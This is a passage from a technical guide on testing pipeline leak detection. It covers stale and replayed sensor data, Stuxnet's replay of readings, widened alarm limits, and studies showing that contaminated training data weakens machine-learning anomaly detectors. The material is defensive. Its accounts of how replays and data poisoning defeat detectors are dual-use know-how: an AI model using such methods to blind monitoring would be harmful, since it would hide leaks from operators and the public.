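Before adjusting a meter, the technician should record its error. Engineers can then correct the stored readings and recalculate the balance back to the previous calibration, allowing for any uncertainty about when the error began. If the outlet meter had been reading 8 m³/h too high all along, an hour with a recorded imbalance of 5 m³/h had a true imbalance of 13 m³/h and should have set off the alarm.

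## Testing for stale telemetry

A stale reading was correct when the instrument took it, so a technician who calibrates the meter finds nothing wrong. On the example line, an outflow of 1,000 m³/h measured at noon no longer describes the pipeline at six o'clock if a leak has opened since. Testers need to know how old each value was when the detector used it, but the system's records often don't show this.

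### How an old value comes to look current

The simplest cause of stale telemetry is a lost link. If the radio at the outlet station fails, many SCADA systems keep the last outflow value on the screen, usually marked in some way. OPC UA, a widely used standard for passing industrial data between programs, gives readings two time stamps and a status code. The source time stamp comes from the device and shows when the value last changed. The server time stamp comes from the program that collects the readings and shows when it received the value or last confirmed it was accurate. The status code rates the value as good, uncertain or bad.

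A value held after a lost link should have the status "uncertain". According to OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, its server time stamp shows only when the program last checked the link, and there is no longer a record of when the value was last known to be true. Under OPC Foundation's *DataValue*, the source time stamp can also move forward to the latest recovery attempt. A six-hour-old value may therefore have two time stamps that are seconds old, and only the status code shows the problem.

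A transmitter can also freeze while its link keeps working. The status stays good and the server time stamp stays current, but the source time stamp grows old. A healthy reading that has not changed looks the same. In an OPC Foundation example, a device last sent a value three minutes ago, but the server time stamp still advances every half second because receiving no new value over a good connection means that the value has not changed.

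Some remote terminal units store readings during an outage and send them when the link returns. The source time stamps are correct, but a program that sorts readings by arrival time will treat the backlog as current.

Clock faults can also disrupt monitoring. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a grid operator that had not replaced a failed GPS clock in its control system. When staff replaced it, a wrong setting in the software that distributes the time led to a loss of SCADA monitoring and control. Smaller clock errors are harder to notice. Suppose the outlet station's clock on the example line runs ten minutes slow, so the balance compares the inflow with an outflow from ten minutes earlier or later. This makes no difference while the flow is steady, but when the flow changes by 100 m³/h, the mismatch adds or removes 100 × 10/60, or about 17 m³, in that hour. Depending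 on the direction of the error, this either sets off a false alarm or reduces the imbalance caused by a 20 m³/h leak to 3 m³ for that hour.

Historians hold old values by design. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* (2025) explains that the programs feeding the company's PI historian ignore any value within a set band around the last one they reported. With a band of 5 m³/h either side, the stored outflow can be wrong by nearly half the example line's alarm limit without any fault. Values that pass this filter then go through compression. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) explains that the historian drops a reading if a straight line between stored readings would reproduce it closely enough, and interpolates along that line when a program requests the missing value.

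Replaying old readings leaves the least trace. If they enter the data stream inside the controller, every time stamp added after that point is current and every status is good.

| What happens | Source time stamp | Server time stamp | Quality flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails and the last value stays | When the fault appeared, or the last attempt to recover | Last check of the link | Uncertain |
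| The transmitter freezes but the link works | Last change in the value | Current | Good |
| Stored readings arrive late | Time of measurement | Time of arrival | Good |
| The device's clock is wrong | Wrong | Correct | Good |
| The historian fills a gap | The time the program asked for | – | Interpolated, if the historian supplies the flag |
| The controller replays old readings | Current | Current | Good |

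### Where flags and time stamps disappear

The OPC standard requires programs to check at least whether a value is good, uncertain or bad before using it. A learned detector usually can't do this, because it receives a table with only one number per sensor at each time step. People who prepare these tables often fill empty cells by repeating the last value, which creates stale readings even if SCADA marked the gap correctly.

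Flags can also be wrong before they reach the table. A server that does not support status codes must report every value as good, even when the value's quality is unknown. A value a technician has typed in also counts as good, with a note that it is a local override, but software that keeps only the main rating loses that note.

Data historians can label the values they return. Beckhoff's *UAHAUpdateStatusCode* lists separate codes for raw, calculated and interpolated values, but a program has to request the code and keep it.

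Losing the interpolation flag can make a test misleading. Suppose the outlet link fails just before a 20 m³/h leak opens, and returns six hours later. The historian has an outflow reading of 1,000 m³/h at the start of the gap and 980 at the end, and fills the gap with a straight line between them. When an engineer runs these data through the test copy, the imbalance grows steadily and passes 10 m³/h in the fourth hour. The live detector had not yet received the 980 reading, so it detected no leak for all six hours. The interpolated readings also account for only 60 of the 120 m³ lost. Tests of stale data therefore need a recording of the original messages with their arrival times.

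### A frozen outflow and a 20 m³/h leak

In the live system, the example line's detector continues to use the last outflow it received. Inflow stays constant at 1,000 m³/h, and the stored volume barely changes. The leak reduces the true outflow to 980 m³/h, but the displayed balance is

1,000 − 1,000 − 0 = 0 m³/h

By the time the link returns, the line has lost 120 m³ (6 hours at 20 m³ per hour). With live readings, the alarm would almost certainly have sounded in the first hour, after a loss of about 20 m³.

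Noise is also very unlikely to set off the alarm. The frozen meter no longer contributes any, so the standard deviation of the imbalance falls from 3 to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 m³/h. The chance of an alarm during the six hours is then about one in 40,000. If someone had raised the inflow by 30 m³/h during that time, the frozen outflow reading would have caused an alarm and probably a call to the outlet station. A frozen reading therefore hides a leak best during steady operation, when people have the least reason to check.

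Learned detectors also have difficulty with stale telemetry. Blakely's tests showed that a detector that measures change registers less of it from a stuck sensor than from a healthy one. Detectors that compare levels may also miss the fault, because a lost link usually freezes the reading at a normal value. A forecasting network's predictions may even become more accurate, since a constant is easy to predict.

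A frozen gauge contributed to one of Britain's worst industrial fires. According to *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in the UK, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 its level gauge stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. None of the gauge's three alarms could sound because the displayed level stayed below their thresholds. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it did not work because the contractor had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. The tank was overflowing by 05:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring over 40 people.

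The gauge had stuck intermittently since its service in August, so the site had plenty of warning. Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* gives the investigators' advice to compare a tank's level with pipeline flow and other information, so that staff learn of a failed gauge before the tank overfills. The amount spilled suggests that petrol was entering at more than 600 m³/h by the end. Even at half that rate, this comparison would have shown a mismatch of about 75 m³ within 15 minutes.

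### The slowed scan at Bellingham

Only one reading froze at Buncefield, but nearly all of a pipeline's readings slowed down or stopped at once in Bellingham, Washington. A 16-inch Olympic Pipe Line Company line burst there on 10 June 1999, and about 237,000 gallons of gasoline flowed into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later, and three young people died.

NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002) reconstructs how often SCADA collected new readings that afternoon.

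| Time | Interval between readings | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Until 15:19 | About 3 seconds | Pressure builds after a change of delivery point, and a command to start a pump fails |
| 15:19–15:21 | About 30 seconds | The shift operator phones a station to have a pump shut down |
| 15:21–15:27 | More than 400 seconds | A terminal downstream shuts down and its inlet valve starts to close |
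| 15:27–15:28 | Normal for almost a minute | Staff switch to the backup computer, and the line ruptures at about 15:28 |
| 15:28–15:42 | Almost no new readings | Staff switch back to the first computer |
| 15:42–15:48 | Briefly normal, then about 100 seconds | The first computer recovers |
| From 15:48 | Normal | The line is shut down |

Shortly before the slowdown, a system administrator had added new records to the historical database on the live SCADA system. The NTSB concluded that this work probably caused the problem, although later tests could not reproduce it. The slowed scan was the only sign in the stored records that SCADA was in trouble.

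According to the NTSB, if SCADA had responded to the commands, the shift operator could probably have prevented the pressure surge that ruptured the pipe. The pipe broke where an excavation contractor had damaged it in 1994, and Olympic had misjudged inspection results from the same spot. An unreliable relief valve and repeated unintended closures of the inlet valve also contributed to the rupture.

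The missing readings mattered most afterwards. Just upstream of the closed valve, the pressure fell from 1,494 to 230 psi within about a minute, a strong sign of a rupture. The backup computer recorded the drop, but the shift operators probably could not have seen it before 16:04, and nobody had built a screen to display it. The control room began restarting the line at 16:11. Olympic estimated that a third of the spill, 1,890 of 5,638 barrels, escaped during the restart. The NTSB said in a press release that the SCADA problems kept the operator from promptly recognising the rupture.

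Leak-detection software ran on its own computer, but it took its data from SCADA and needed at least 15 minutes of readings for a baseline. It issued its first alert at 16:29, an hour after the rupture and almost exactly when an employee phoned to report smelling gasoline.

A 15-second limit on the age of readings would have raised a warning at about 15:19, nine minutes before the rupture. The shift operators were already discovering that their commands did not work, so the warning might have changed little. At 16:11 the readings were current again, so the same limit would have allowed the restart. By then the control room needed a rule that someone must recover and review the readings from any gap before restarting the line.

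### Stuxnet and replayed readings

Stuxnet, malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known case of replayed sensor data. Langner (2013) found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that an early variant recorded sensor values for 21 seconds and repeated them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The loop supplied normal-looking values to the operators' screens and any alarm software.

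The variant that became famous in 2010 did not do this, contrary to many accounts. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and suspended the controller's normal program, so the values in memory stopped updating. Any SCADA system reading that memory would have received the speeds from before the attack. Because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, the old values would have looked right.

Replaying recorded sensor readings defeats detectors that only monitor readings, including all of Blakely's, because the replayed data has the right average, noise and relations between sensors. An intruder can do this without understanding the process. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the abstract of a talk by the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli, compares this to burglars who record security video and play it back during the break-in.

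A replay of only some sensors is easier to find. If yesterday's outflow readings replace today's on the example line while the inflow readings stay live, the two will disagree whenever today's flow differs from yesterday's. If the line ran at 1,000 m³/h on both days, the balance shows nothing unusual.

### Freezing, delaying, reordering and replaying recorded data

Before altering any readings, the engineers should check whether the flags reach the detector. In the test copy, they mark one outflow reading as uncertain and follow it through the server, the historian and the data preparation to the detector. They repeat this with an interpolated value and a manual override. Wherever a flag disappears, later stages receive only the number and perhaps a time stamp.

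The **freeze test** holds a sensor's reading at its last value for between one minute and one day, with a leak starting just after the freeze begins. It needs two versions. In one, the reading has the flag that a lost link would produce, and in the other it stays marked "good" with a current server time stamp, as if the transmitter had stuck. Engineers then freeze all the readings from one station together, since they usually share a link. For each trial they record when the system reports the stale data, when the leak alarm sounds and how much fluid escapes in the meantime. If the shift operator receives a warning that the outflow reading is stale, the trial counts as a success even if no leak alarm follows.

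The trial should continue after the link returns. Many flow meters keep a running total even while the radio is down. On the example line, the first total after the six-hour outage would show that 5,880 m³ had left the pipe while 6,000 m³ entered. The noise over six hours is only about 3 × √6, or 7 m³, so the missing 120 m³ should trigger an alarm immediately. A detector that doesn't use the total must wait for a new hourly balance, and some may discard the outage period altogether.

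In the delay test, engineers deliver one station's readings 30 seconds, ten minutes or an hour late, with their original time stamps. A good detector waits for the readings or recalculates the balance when they arrive. In a second test, the engineers shift the source time stamps without delaying the messages, to imitate a wrong clock. Both tests should include changes in flow, because steady flow hides timing errors.

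The **reordering test** mixes a backlog of old readings with live ones, as can happen after an outage. AVEVA's historian writes late arrivals straight to the archive without compressing them, so the stored record may look perfect by the next day even if the live detector replaced a new outflow reading with an older one that arrived later. The test passes if no displayed value is replaced by an older one and the totals match those from the correctly ordered data.

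In the replay test, engineers overwrite data recorded during a leak with data from a leak-free period. They do this for one sensor, for one station and for the whole line, using leak-free data from the same flow and from a different flow. Keeping the old time stamps imitates an accident, such as a test recording left connected, and an age limit should catch it. If the time stamps are current, the detector can judge only the values. It will probably miss a replay of the whole line, and the engineers should record this as a limit of the method. They also need to find out whether anything outside the replayed data would reveal the leak.

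Each check for stale data also needs a run on at least a month of unaltered recordings, to count its false alarms.

### Age limits and noise checks

An age limit marks a reading as stale when too much time has passed since its measurement. Each sensor needs its own limit, based on how often it normally reports and how much fluid could leak undetected. Suppose the outlet link on the example line has gaps of more than 30 seconds four times a day, but gaps of more than five minutes only once a month. A five-minute limit would cause one warning a month, and a 20 m³/h leak would release less than 2 m³ before the warning. A buried temperature sensor could reasonably have a limit of an hour.

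Setting the limits takes some experimenting. *Stale Data Detection*, a user guide for grid-control software, warns that wrong settings will mark healthy readings as suspect. Too many warnings would recreate the conditions at San Pedro Bay, where staff blamed a leak alarm on frequent communication losses. It may be better to show "no leak detection since 14:05" beside the imbalance than to add an alarm for every short gap. The detector should also stop calculating a balance from the stale value, since a displayed imbalance of zero looks reassuring.

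Age limits work poorly on historian data. AVEVA recommends one work shift, for example eight hours, as the longest time between stored values, so the last stored value from a working sensor with a steady reading may be older than the six-hour freeze. Engineers can shorten the interval for important sensors. Rockwell Automation's *Historian Point Type parameters* describes a separate setting that limits how long the interface may go without reporting. Once that time has passed, the interface sends the next reading even if it hasn't changed. If the limit is one minute and nothing arrives for five minutes, something has failed.

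A noise check finds sensors that keep sending messages after their readings freeze. Suppose the example line's outlet meter reports every 30 seconds, its readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 m³/h, and SCADA rounds them to whole numbers. Two successive readings will match about one time in seven, but ten identical readings in a row will occur by chance less than once in five years. A rule that flags ten identical readings would catch the six-hour freeze in about five minutes, by which time less than 2 m³ would have leaked.

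Real meters often smooth their output, which makes repeats more common. A stopped line may correctly read exactly zero for hours, so the rule has to change when the pumps stop. The rule also has to use raw readings, because compression removes the noise it depends on.

A replay has realistic noise, but an exact copy can still be recognisable. With the same meter, the chance that 20 successive readings match any given earlier stretch of 20 is about one in 10¹⁷. If the latest 20 are compared with every stretch from the past year, the probability of a chance match is still far less than one in a billion. The search takes little computation and would find a simple loop, but not a replay that an intruder has disguised.

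### Sequence numbers and authenticated messages

If the sending device numbers its messages consecutively, the receiver can detect missing, repeated and reordered messages without relying on a clock. The receiver needs a rule for restarts, when the counter may return to zero. Without one, the system could reject every reading from a replacement controller.

Anyone who can alter a message can also alter its number. Authentication lets the receiver detect this by adding a code that the device calculates from the message, its number and a secret key. If someone puts a new number on an old message, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Many older controllers cannot calculate this code, and the company has to store and replace the keys safely for as long as the equipment lasts.

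Both methods prove that a message is new, but the value inside it may still be old. A frozen transmitter connected to a working controller will keep producing correctly numbered and authenticated messages. So will a controller in which malware has replaced the readings, as Stuxnet did, because the substitution happens before the controller writes the message.

A heartbeat counter can reveal that a controller's program has stopped, even though the communication hardware may still be answering requests from memory. The program adds one to a number every second and sends it with the readings, so if the program stops, the number stops increasing. Malware inside the controller could imitate the counter. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a grid operator's summary of a failed link between two control centres, also recommends robust heartbeats.

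### Physical watermarking

A control system can test whether readings are live by making a small, random change to the process and checking the readings for its effect. Replayed readings contain the effects of earlier changes instead. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli first proposed this test, and *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys the methods that followed.

The controller normally calculates the best command, u\*. With a watermark it sends

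u = u\* + Δu

where Δu is random noise with mean zero and variance Q. The detector knows Δu, predicts the next reading from a model of the process, and scores the squared difference between prediction and reading, divided by its usual variance P. For a process with one sensor and one control, the average score is 1 in normal operation. During a replay it settles at

1 + 2c²b²Q / (P(1 − a²))

where b is the effect of a command on the process, c the effect of the process on the reading, and a the share of a prediction error that remains at the next step. Without a watermark, Q is zero and the score is 1, exactly as in normal operation. If b and c are 1, a is 0.5 and Q equals P, the score rises to about 3.7. (In systems where a is greater than 1, prediction errors grow instead of fading, and a replay reveals itself without a watermark.)

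Watermarking makes control worse. Liu and colleagues show that the loss of control performance is also proportional to Q, so a watermark that doubles the rise in the score also doubles the loss. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) therefore judges a watermark by both its detection rate and the loss of performance.

On the example line, a computer could randomly raise or lower the target flow by 5 m³/h each hour, with equal probability. The detector subtracts 1,000 m³/h from each hourly outlet reading, multiplies the result by +1 if the target was raised or −1 if it was lowered, and averages the results over 12 hours. If the outlet meter has noise of 2 m³/h and the change reaches it within the hour, live readings average about 5 m³/h, while frozen or replayed readings average near zero. An alarm that sounds when the average falls below 3 m³/h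 would miss about 3% of replays and cause a false alarm roughly once in five years.

A 20 m³/h leak would lose 240 m³ during the 12-hour check. Faster changes would shorten the check only if the outlet had time to respond to each one. Halving the change to 2.5 m³/h would lengthen the check to 48 hours for the same rate of false alarms. The constant adjustments also wear pumps and valves and disturb the stored volume, which could make the ordinary leak alarm less sensitive.

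Most watermark designs need an accurate model of the process, which is expensive to build. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) developed a method that learns the model while the watermark is running. They proved that it converges to the best design for a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time. A pipeline that carries several products meets that condition only approximately. Some more capable adversaries can also defeat the basic scheme. Another type of watermark alters the sensor's signal instead of the process and removes the alteration at the receiving end. It does not affect control performance, but it needs suitable equipment at each sensor.

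Recorded data cannot respond to a new command, so the test copy needs a simulated pipeline, followed by a small trial on the real line with the control room's agreement. Companies can get part of the benefit by checking how the outflow responds to changes they already make, such as starting a pump or changing a delivery rate. The response should have roughly the expected size and delay. A frozen meter will always fail this check, though an intruder who can predict a scheduled change may be able to fake the response.

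## Testing for changed alarm thresholds and corrupted training data

A detector with accurate, current readings still raises no alarm if its alarm limit is missing or too wide. Sometimes nobody set a limit, so SCADA only displays the reading. Staff may have widened the limit to stop nuisance alarms, often with approval. An intruder or an employee who skipped the approval process may have changed it, or a software update may have restored the default values. With a machine-learning detector, engineers may have retrained the model on data that contained the fault, so the detector now treats it as normal.

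No single test finds all of these problems. Comparing the live settings with an approved list reveals unauthorised changes, but not a limit missing from the list or one that managers approved at too high a value. If the list covers only the alarm limit, the comparison also misses bad retraining, which can lower the anomaly scores for real leaks without changing the limit.

### Eleven hours without an alarm at Main Pass

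On the evening of 15 November 2023, an underwater 18-inch crude-oil pipeline began leaking in the Main Pass area off Louisiana. About 1.1 million gallons (4,200 m³) escaped, more than at Marshall. Third Coast Infrastructure owned the line and its affiliate Panther Operating Company ran it. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the leak to a fitting that lost its seal when the pipeline moved, and criticises the company for not addressing the hazards that caused the movement. The spill did not result from an AI failure or tampering.

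According to an Associated Press account in Insurance Journal, the control room operator noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes after starting his shift at 18:00. The readings showed less oil leaving the pipeline than entering it, and at around 00:30 the outflow fell to zero. He said his supervisor had recommended against shutting down as the pressure dropped through the evening. Even with no oil arriving, he and his colleagues blamed the equipment and kept the line running. The day shift saw the trend in the data and began the shutdown at around 06:30, completing it by 09:00.

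The NTSB found that the SCADA readings had indicated a leak for more than 11 hours without setting off an alarm. It also found that the operator failed to shut down because it was uncertain about the SCADA data, and that this failure contributed to the size of the spill.

Third Coast afterwards added a leak-detection alarm to SCADA, with a tolerance derived from historical flow patterns, and began installing leak-detection software specifically for this pipeline. These changes show fairly clearly that SCADA had been displaying the inflow and outflow without an alarm on the difference between them. The NTSB's summary does not list the pressure limits. A low-pressure alarm may also have been missing, or its limit may have been set below the lowest pressure reached.

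An alarm with almost any limit on the flow difference would have detected the leak. If all the oil escaped in the 14 hours before the line was fully shut down, the leak averaged about 300 m³/h, thirty times the alarm limit on the example line. Even with the limit set at half the inflow, the alarm would have sounded by 00:30.

It is less certain that the night shift would have acted on the alarm. They already doubted the readings, and the operators at San Pedro Bay explained away one alarm after another. But the day shift at Main Pass, who had not spent the night explaining the data away, found them convincing enough to decide to shut down without any alarm. An alarm at 19:00 might have made the night shift reconsider before they settled on an explanation.

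The regulator's claims are still allegations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Record Fine Against Pipeline Operator* (2026) announced a proposed civil penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther, the largest PHMSA had ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. According to Offshore (2026), PHMSA alleged that the company lacked proper emergency procedures and did not adequately assess the risks to the pipeline or maintain it. A Third Coast spokesperson replied that some of the allegations were inaccurate and went beyond established precedent.

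### Finding limits that nobody set

Before Main Pass, another pipeline had failed without an alarm. In that NTSB case, a gas pipeline ruptured in Florida and the pressure fell on three connected lines, but SCADA generated no alarms. The shift operator saw nothing unusual in the lower pressure and gas volume for that time of day.

A limit can also exist without being connected to the equipment that should act on it. BOEM, the US agency for offshore energy, investigated an oil spill in December 2006 that followed a ship drifting off its position near a pipeline. The panel concluded human error had made the spill worse. Someone had bypassed the shutdown valves for oil arriving at a platform, and those valves were not connected to the pressure sensors on the outgoing line.

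The **ramp test** finds missing limits. Engineers load a fresh export of the live settings into the test copy and feed it noise-free readings. They lower the outflow reading by 1 m³/h at a time and note when the alarm sounds. On the example line, it should sound when the imbalance reaches 11 m³/h. If the outflow reading reaches zero without an alarm, either nobody set a limit or something has disconnected it. This test would have exposed the gap at Main Pass within minutes.

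The engineers repeat the ramp for each pressure, flow and tank level reading, and for each operating condition, since some systems switch to wider limits during start-up. They should use a list of the leaks the company needs to detect to decide which readings to test. If they work from the list of existing alarms instead, they will not test readings that have no alarm.

### Raising the limit from 10 to 15 m³/h

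When a limit does exist, the usual pressure is to widen it. On the example line, an alarm limit of 15 m³/h would almost end false alarms. In theory, random noise would exceed it about once in 400 years, compared with once every 97 days at the usual limit of 10. But the chance that a 10 m³/h leak sets off the alarm in any one hour falls from 50% to

P(Z > (15 − 10)/3) = 0.048

so the average wait grows from 2 hours to about 21, and the average loss from 20 m³ to about 210 m³.

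| Alarm limit (m³/h) | Average time between false alarms | Average hours to detect a 10 m³/h leak | Average loss (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 days | 2.0 | 20 |
| 11 | 11 months | 2.7 | 27 |
| 12 | 3.6 years | 4.0 | 40 |
| 13 | 16 years | 6.3 | 63 |
| 14 | 75 years | 11 | 110 |
| 15 | 400 years | 21 | 210 |

The first increase, from 10 to 11 m³/h, is easy to defend because it removes most of the false alarms and adds less than an hour to the average detection time. Going from 14 to 15 adds ten hours and removes only false alarms so rare that few people would encounter one in their lifetime. A company can still reach 15 through five separate requests to raise the limit by 1 m³/h if each reviewer compares the new limit only with the previous one.

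In the table, all false alarms come from random noise. In practice, many come from start-ups, product changes and bad communications, and a higher limit may not stop those. If start-ups on the example line cause imbalances of 20 m³/h, raising the limit to 15 m³/h would remove nearly all the sensitivity shown in the table without stopping the start-up alarms. A separate limit for start-ups is better, but it has to switch off afterwards. If the 30 m³/h start-up limit calculated earlier stayed in force during steady flow, a 20 m³/h leak would take 97 days on average to set off the hourly alarm.

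Some nuisance alarms can be stopped without changing their limits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Freeport LNG explosion pinned on procedural, safeguard shortcomings* summarises a report on an explosion at a gas-liquefaction plant. The report cites alarm fatigue, with alarms sounding constantly for equipment that had been out of service for years. Removing those alarms would not have reduced protection. The report also criticises the plant for revising its tank procedures without management of change, the formal review that industrial companies require before altering equipment, settings or procedures.

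Changing other settings can do the same harm as widening the alarm limit, and a review that checks only the limit would miss it. Suppose the limit stays at 10 m³/h, but an engineer requires the imbalance to exceed it for three hours in a row before the alarm sounds. With a 10 m³/h leak, the imbalance exceeds the limit in half of all hours, and three such hours in a row take 14 hours on average to occur. By then the line has lost 140 m³.

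### When the training data contain a leak

Retraining can widen a limit without anyone requesting the change. Suppose a program resets the example line's limit once a year to the imbalance that only 0.043% of the past year's hours exceeded, or about four hours out of 8,766. After a leak-free year, the limit is 10 m³/h.

Now suppose a 10 m³/h leak ran for 88 hours that year, because staff took its alarms for a meter fault, and nobody removed those hours from the data. They make up only 1% of the year, but they include nearly all of its highest imbalances. The new limit t has to satisfy

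0.01 × P(Z > (t − 10)/3) = 0.00043

which gives about 15.2 m³/h. The next leak of the same size would run for 23 hours on average and lose about 230 m³. Less than four days of bad data has therefore done as much damage as raising the limit to 15 by hand.

The new alarm at Main Pass could have a similar weakness, since its tolerance comes from historical flow patterns. If a meter was wrong or oil was already escaping during the period the company used, the tolerance will be too wide.

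Research on corrupted training data began with detectors that retrain continuously. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested one such detector, an autoencoder, on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for research, and found it resilient to all ten relevant attacks. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that someone who controls a few sensors can corrupt the retraining so that the detector later misses an attack. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that such detectors are safe. Leaving periods that raised an alarm out of the retraining data helps with obvious faults, but the data will still include every leak the detector missed.

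### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Most companies retrain their detectors periodically from stored records. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using 11 detectors and the SWaT recordings. Each detector was meant to train only on normal data, but the researchers added samples from periods of attack as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean data. They picked these samples at random in one version and chose those most like normal operation in another. In a third version, they instead added a little noise to some of the normal samples. They ran every combination three times.

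The main measure was F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal samples that the detector flags. The table gives the F1 with clean training data and the lowest average F1 among the 12 contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What it compares a new sample with | Abnormal samples missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
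|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 successive samples | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How densely nearby training samples cluster | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training samples | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of the sample | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest training sample | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
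| One-class SVM | A boundary around the training data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | The main directions of normal variation | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram detector | The usual spread of each channel separately | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | The nearest large cluster of training samples | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the training data | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
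| Minimum covariance determinant | The centre of the most typical training data | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Four of the five detectors that did best with clean data lost at least half their F1 at the lowest level of contamination, 1% randomly chosen attack samples. The local outlier factor fell to about 0.40, nearest neighbours to 0.34, the angle-based detector to 0.31 and the LSTM autoencoder to 0.44. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest F1 at 10%.

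How the detectors calculate their scores probably explains much of this. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the fifth-closest training sample, so five samples of a past fault can make the same fault look normal. Principal component analysis summarises all the training data in a few directions, and a small share of bad samples moves those directions only slightly.

Isolation forest got no measurably worse with corrupted training data, but it missed 42% of abnormal samples even with clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider principal component analysis and the one-class SVM the best compromise in their setup, and both also train quickly. A company that is sure of its training data might still prefer the local outlier factor, which missed only 14%, but the example of the 88-hour leak suggests that few companies could be that sure.

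The study's most important limitation is that, after each round of contaminated training, the researchers set a new threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks. A pipeline company rarely has such data and often sets the threshold from the same records it uses for training. On the example line, the 88 hours caused harm only through their effect on the threshold, since the balance itself never changed. The stability of principal component analysis shown in the table does not protect against this kind of harm.

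Other limits also affect how far the results apply to pipelines:

- All the data came from one water-treatment plant, where 12% of the samples were abnormal. Leaks are far rarer, so the F1 values would be different on a pipeline.
- The thresholds were chosen to give the best F1 and not to meet a false-alarm budget.
- The researchers tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, but left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings.
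- For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they divided the samples at random, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.
- The contamination was not the worst that a skilled adversary could devise.

Added noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was small, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each channel. The study did not test sustained bias, such as a meter that reads 8 m³/h too high for months.

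Engineers can run a similar experiment on the test copy of their own detector. They add recorded or simulated leak hours to the training data as if they were normal, retrain with those hours making up 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the data, and measure how much longer the detector takes to find a separate set of leaks. They should do this once with a threshold set from clean data and once with a threshold set from the contaminated data. Comparing the results shows whether the company needs to protect the model, the threshold or both.

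### Rescoring known leaks after every change

The best general test for a changed setting or model is a regression test, in which engineers run a fixed set of known leaks through the test copy after every change. The set might contain recordings of past withdrawals and real leaks, along with simulated leaks that begin at many different times. Engineers must never use these recordings for training or tuning, or the detector may learn to find only the test leaks.

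The size of the test leaks matters more than their number. Raising the alarm limit from 10 to 15 m³/h increases the average time to detect a 20 m³/h leak from 1.0 to only 1.05 hours, so a test set of large leaks would show almost no change. The same increase reduces the share of 10 m³/h leaks detected within six hours from 98% to 26%.

Smaller changes are easier to see in the detection time than in the number of leaks found. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 m³/h lowers the share of leaks detected within six hours from 98% to 94%, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance. In a set of 100 leaks, the same change would raise the total detection time from about 200 hours to 270. Each recording contains the same noise before and after the change, so a higher limit can never make the alarm sound sooner, and the change of limit would be the only possible cause of the increase.

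Every run also needs leak-free recordings to show whether false alarms have increased. One of these recordings should stay the same from year to year so that results are comparable, and another should come from recent months.

Testers need to compare results with those of the original detector as well as the previous version. In the series of five increases, each step adds between 7 and 100 m³ to the average loss, and only a comparison with the original detector shows that the average loss has grown tenfold.

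### Checking live settings against a signed copy

Tests with known leaks check the version that engineers load into the test copy, which may differ from the one running in the control room. To check for differences, the company keeps a reference copy of the approved settings on a separate computer, where nobody can change it from a SCADA account. The reference copy carries a digital signature, a code that an approver calculates from the file with a secret key. If someone alters even one digit of the file, the signature no longer matches.

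A separate program then reads the settings from the live detector at regular intervals and compares them with the reference. It should read the values in the detector's memory, since a settings file on disk may contain a change that takes effect only at the next restart. The reference has to cover everything that affects whether an alarm sounds:

- the limits for each operating condition, and how long an imbalance must last
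- the balancing period, the scaling factors and the cut-off of any alarm filter
- a fingerprint of the model file, which is a short code that changes if the file does

To test the comparison, engineers alter one item at a time in the test copy and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act. They should also change a setting and then change it back. If an intruder raises the limit for six hours, a comparison run once a day at a random time has a 25% chance of detecting the change, while an hourly comparison will detect it every time. The engineers also restart the detector, install an update and restore a backup, because each of these can bring back old values without anyone changing a setting.

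When there is a mismatch, the control room should restore the approved settings and investigate, because the mismatch does not show who made the change or why. The engineers should then run the readings from the affected period through the test copy with the correct limit. Any alarm this produces may indicate a leak that nobody has heard about.

A control room can get some warning of a changed threshold by counting false alarms, without reading any settings. At a limit of 10 m³/h, the example line should have nearly four false alarms a year, and the chance of having none in a year is only about 2%. A year without any is therefore suspicious, though that is a long time to wait for evidence.

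### Two approvals and a complete log

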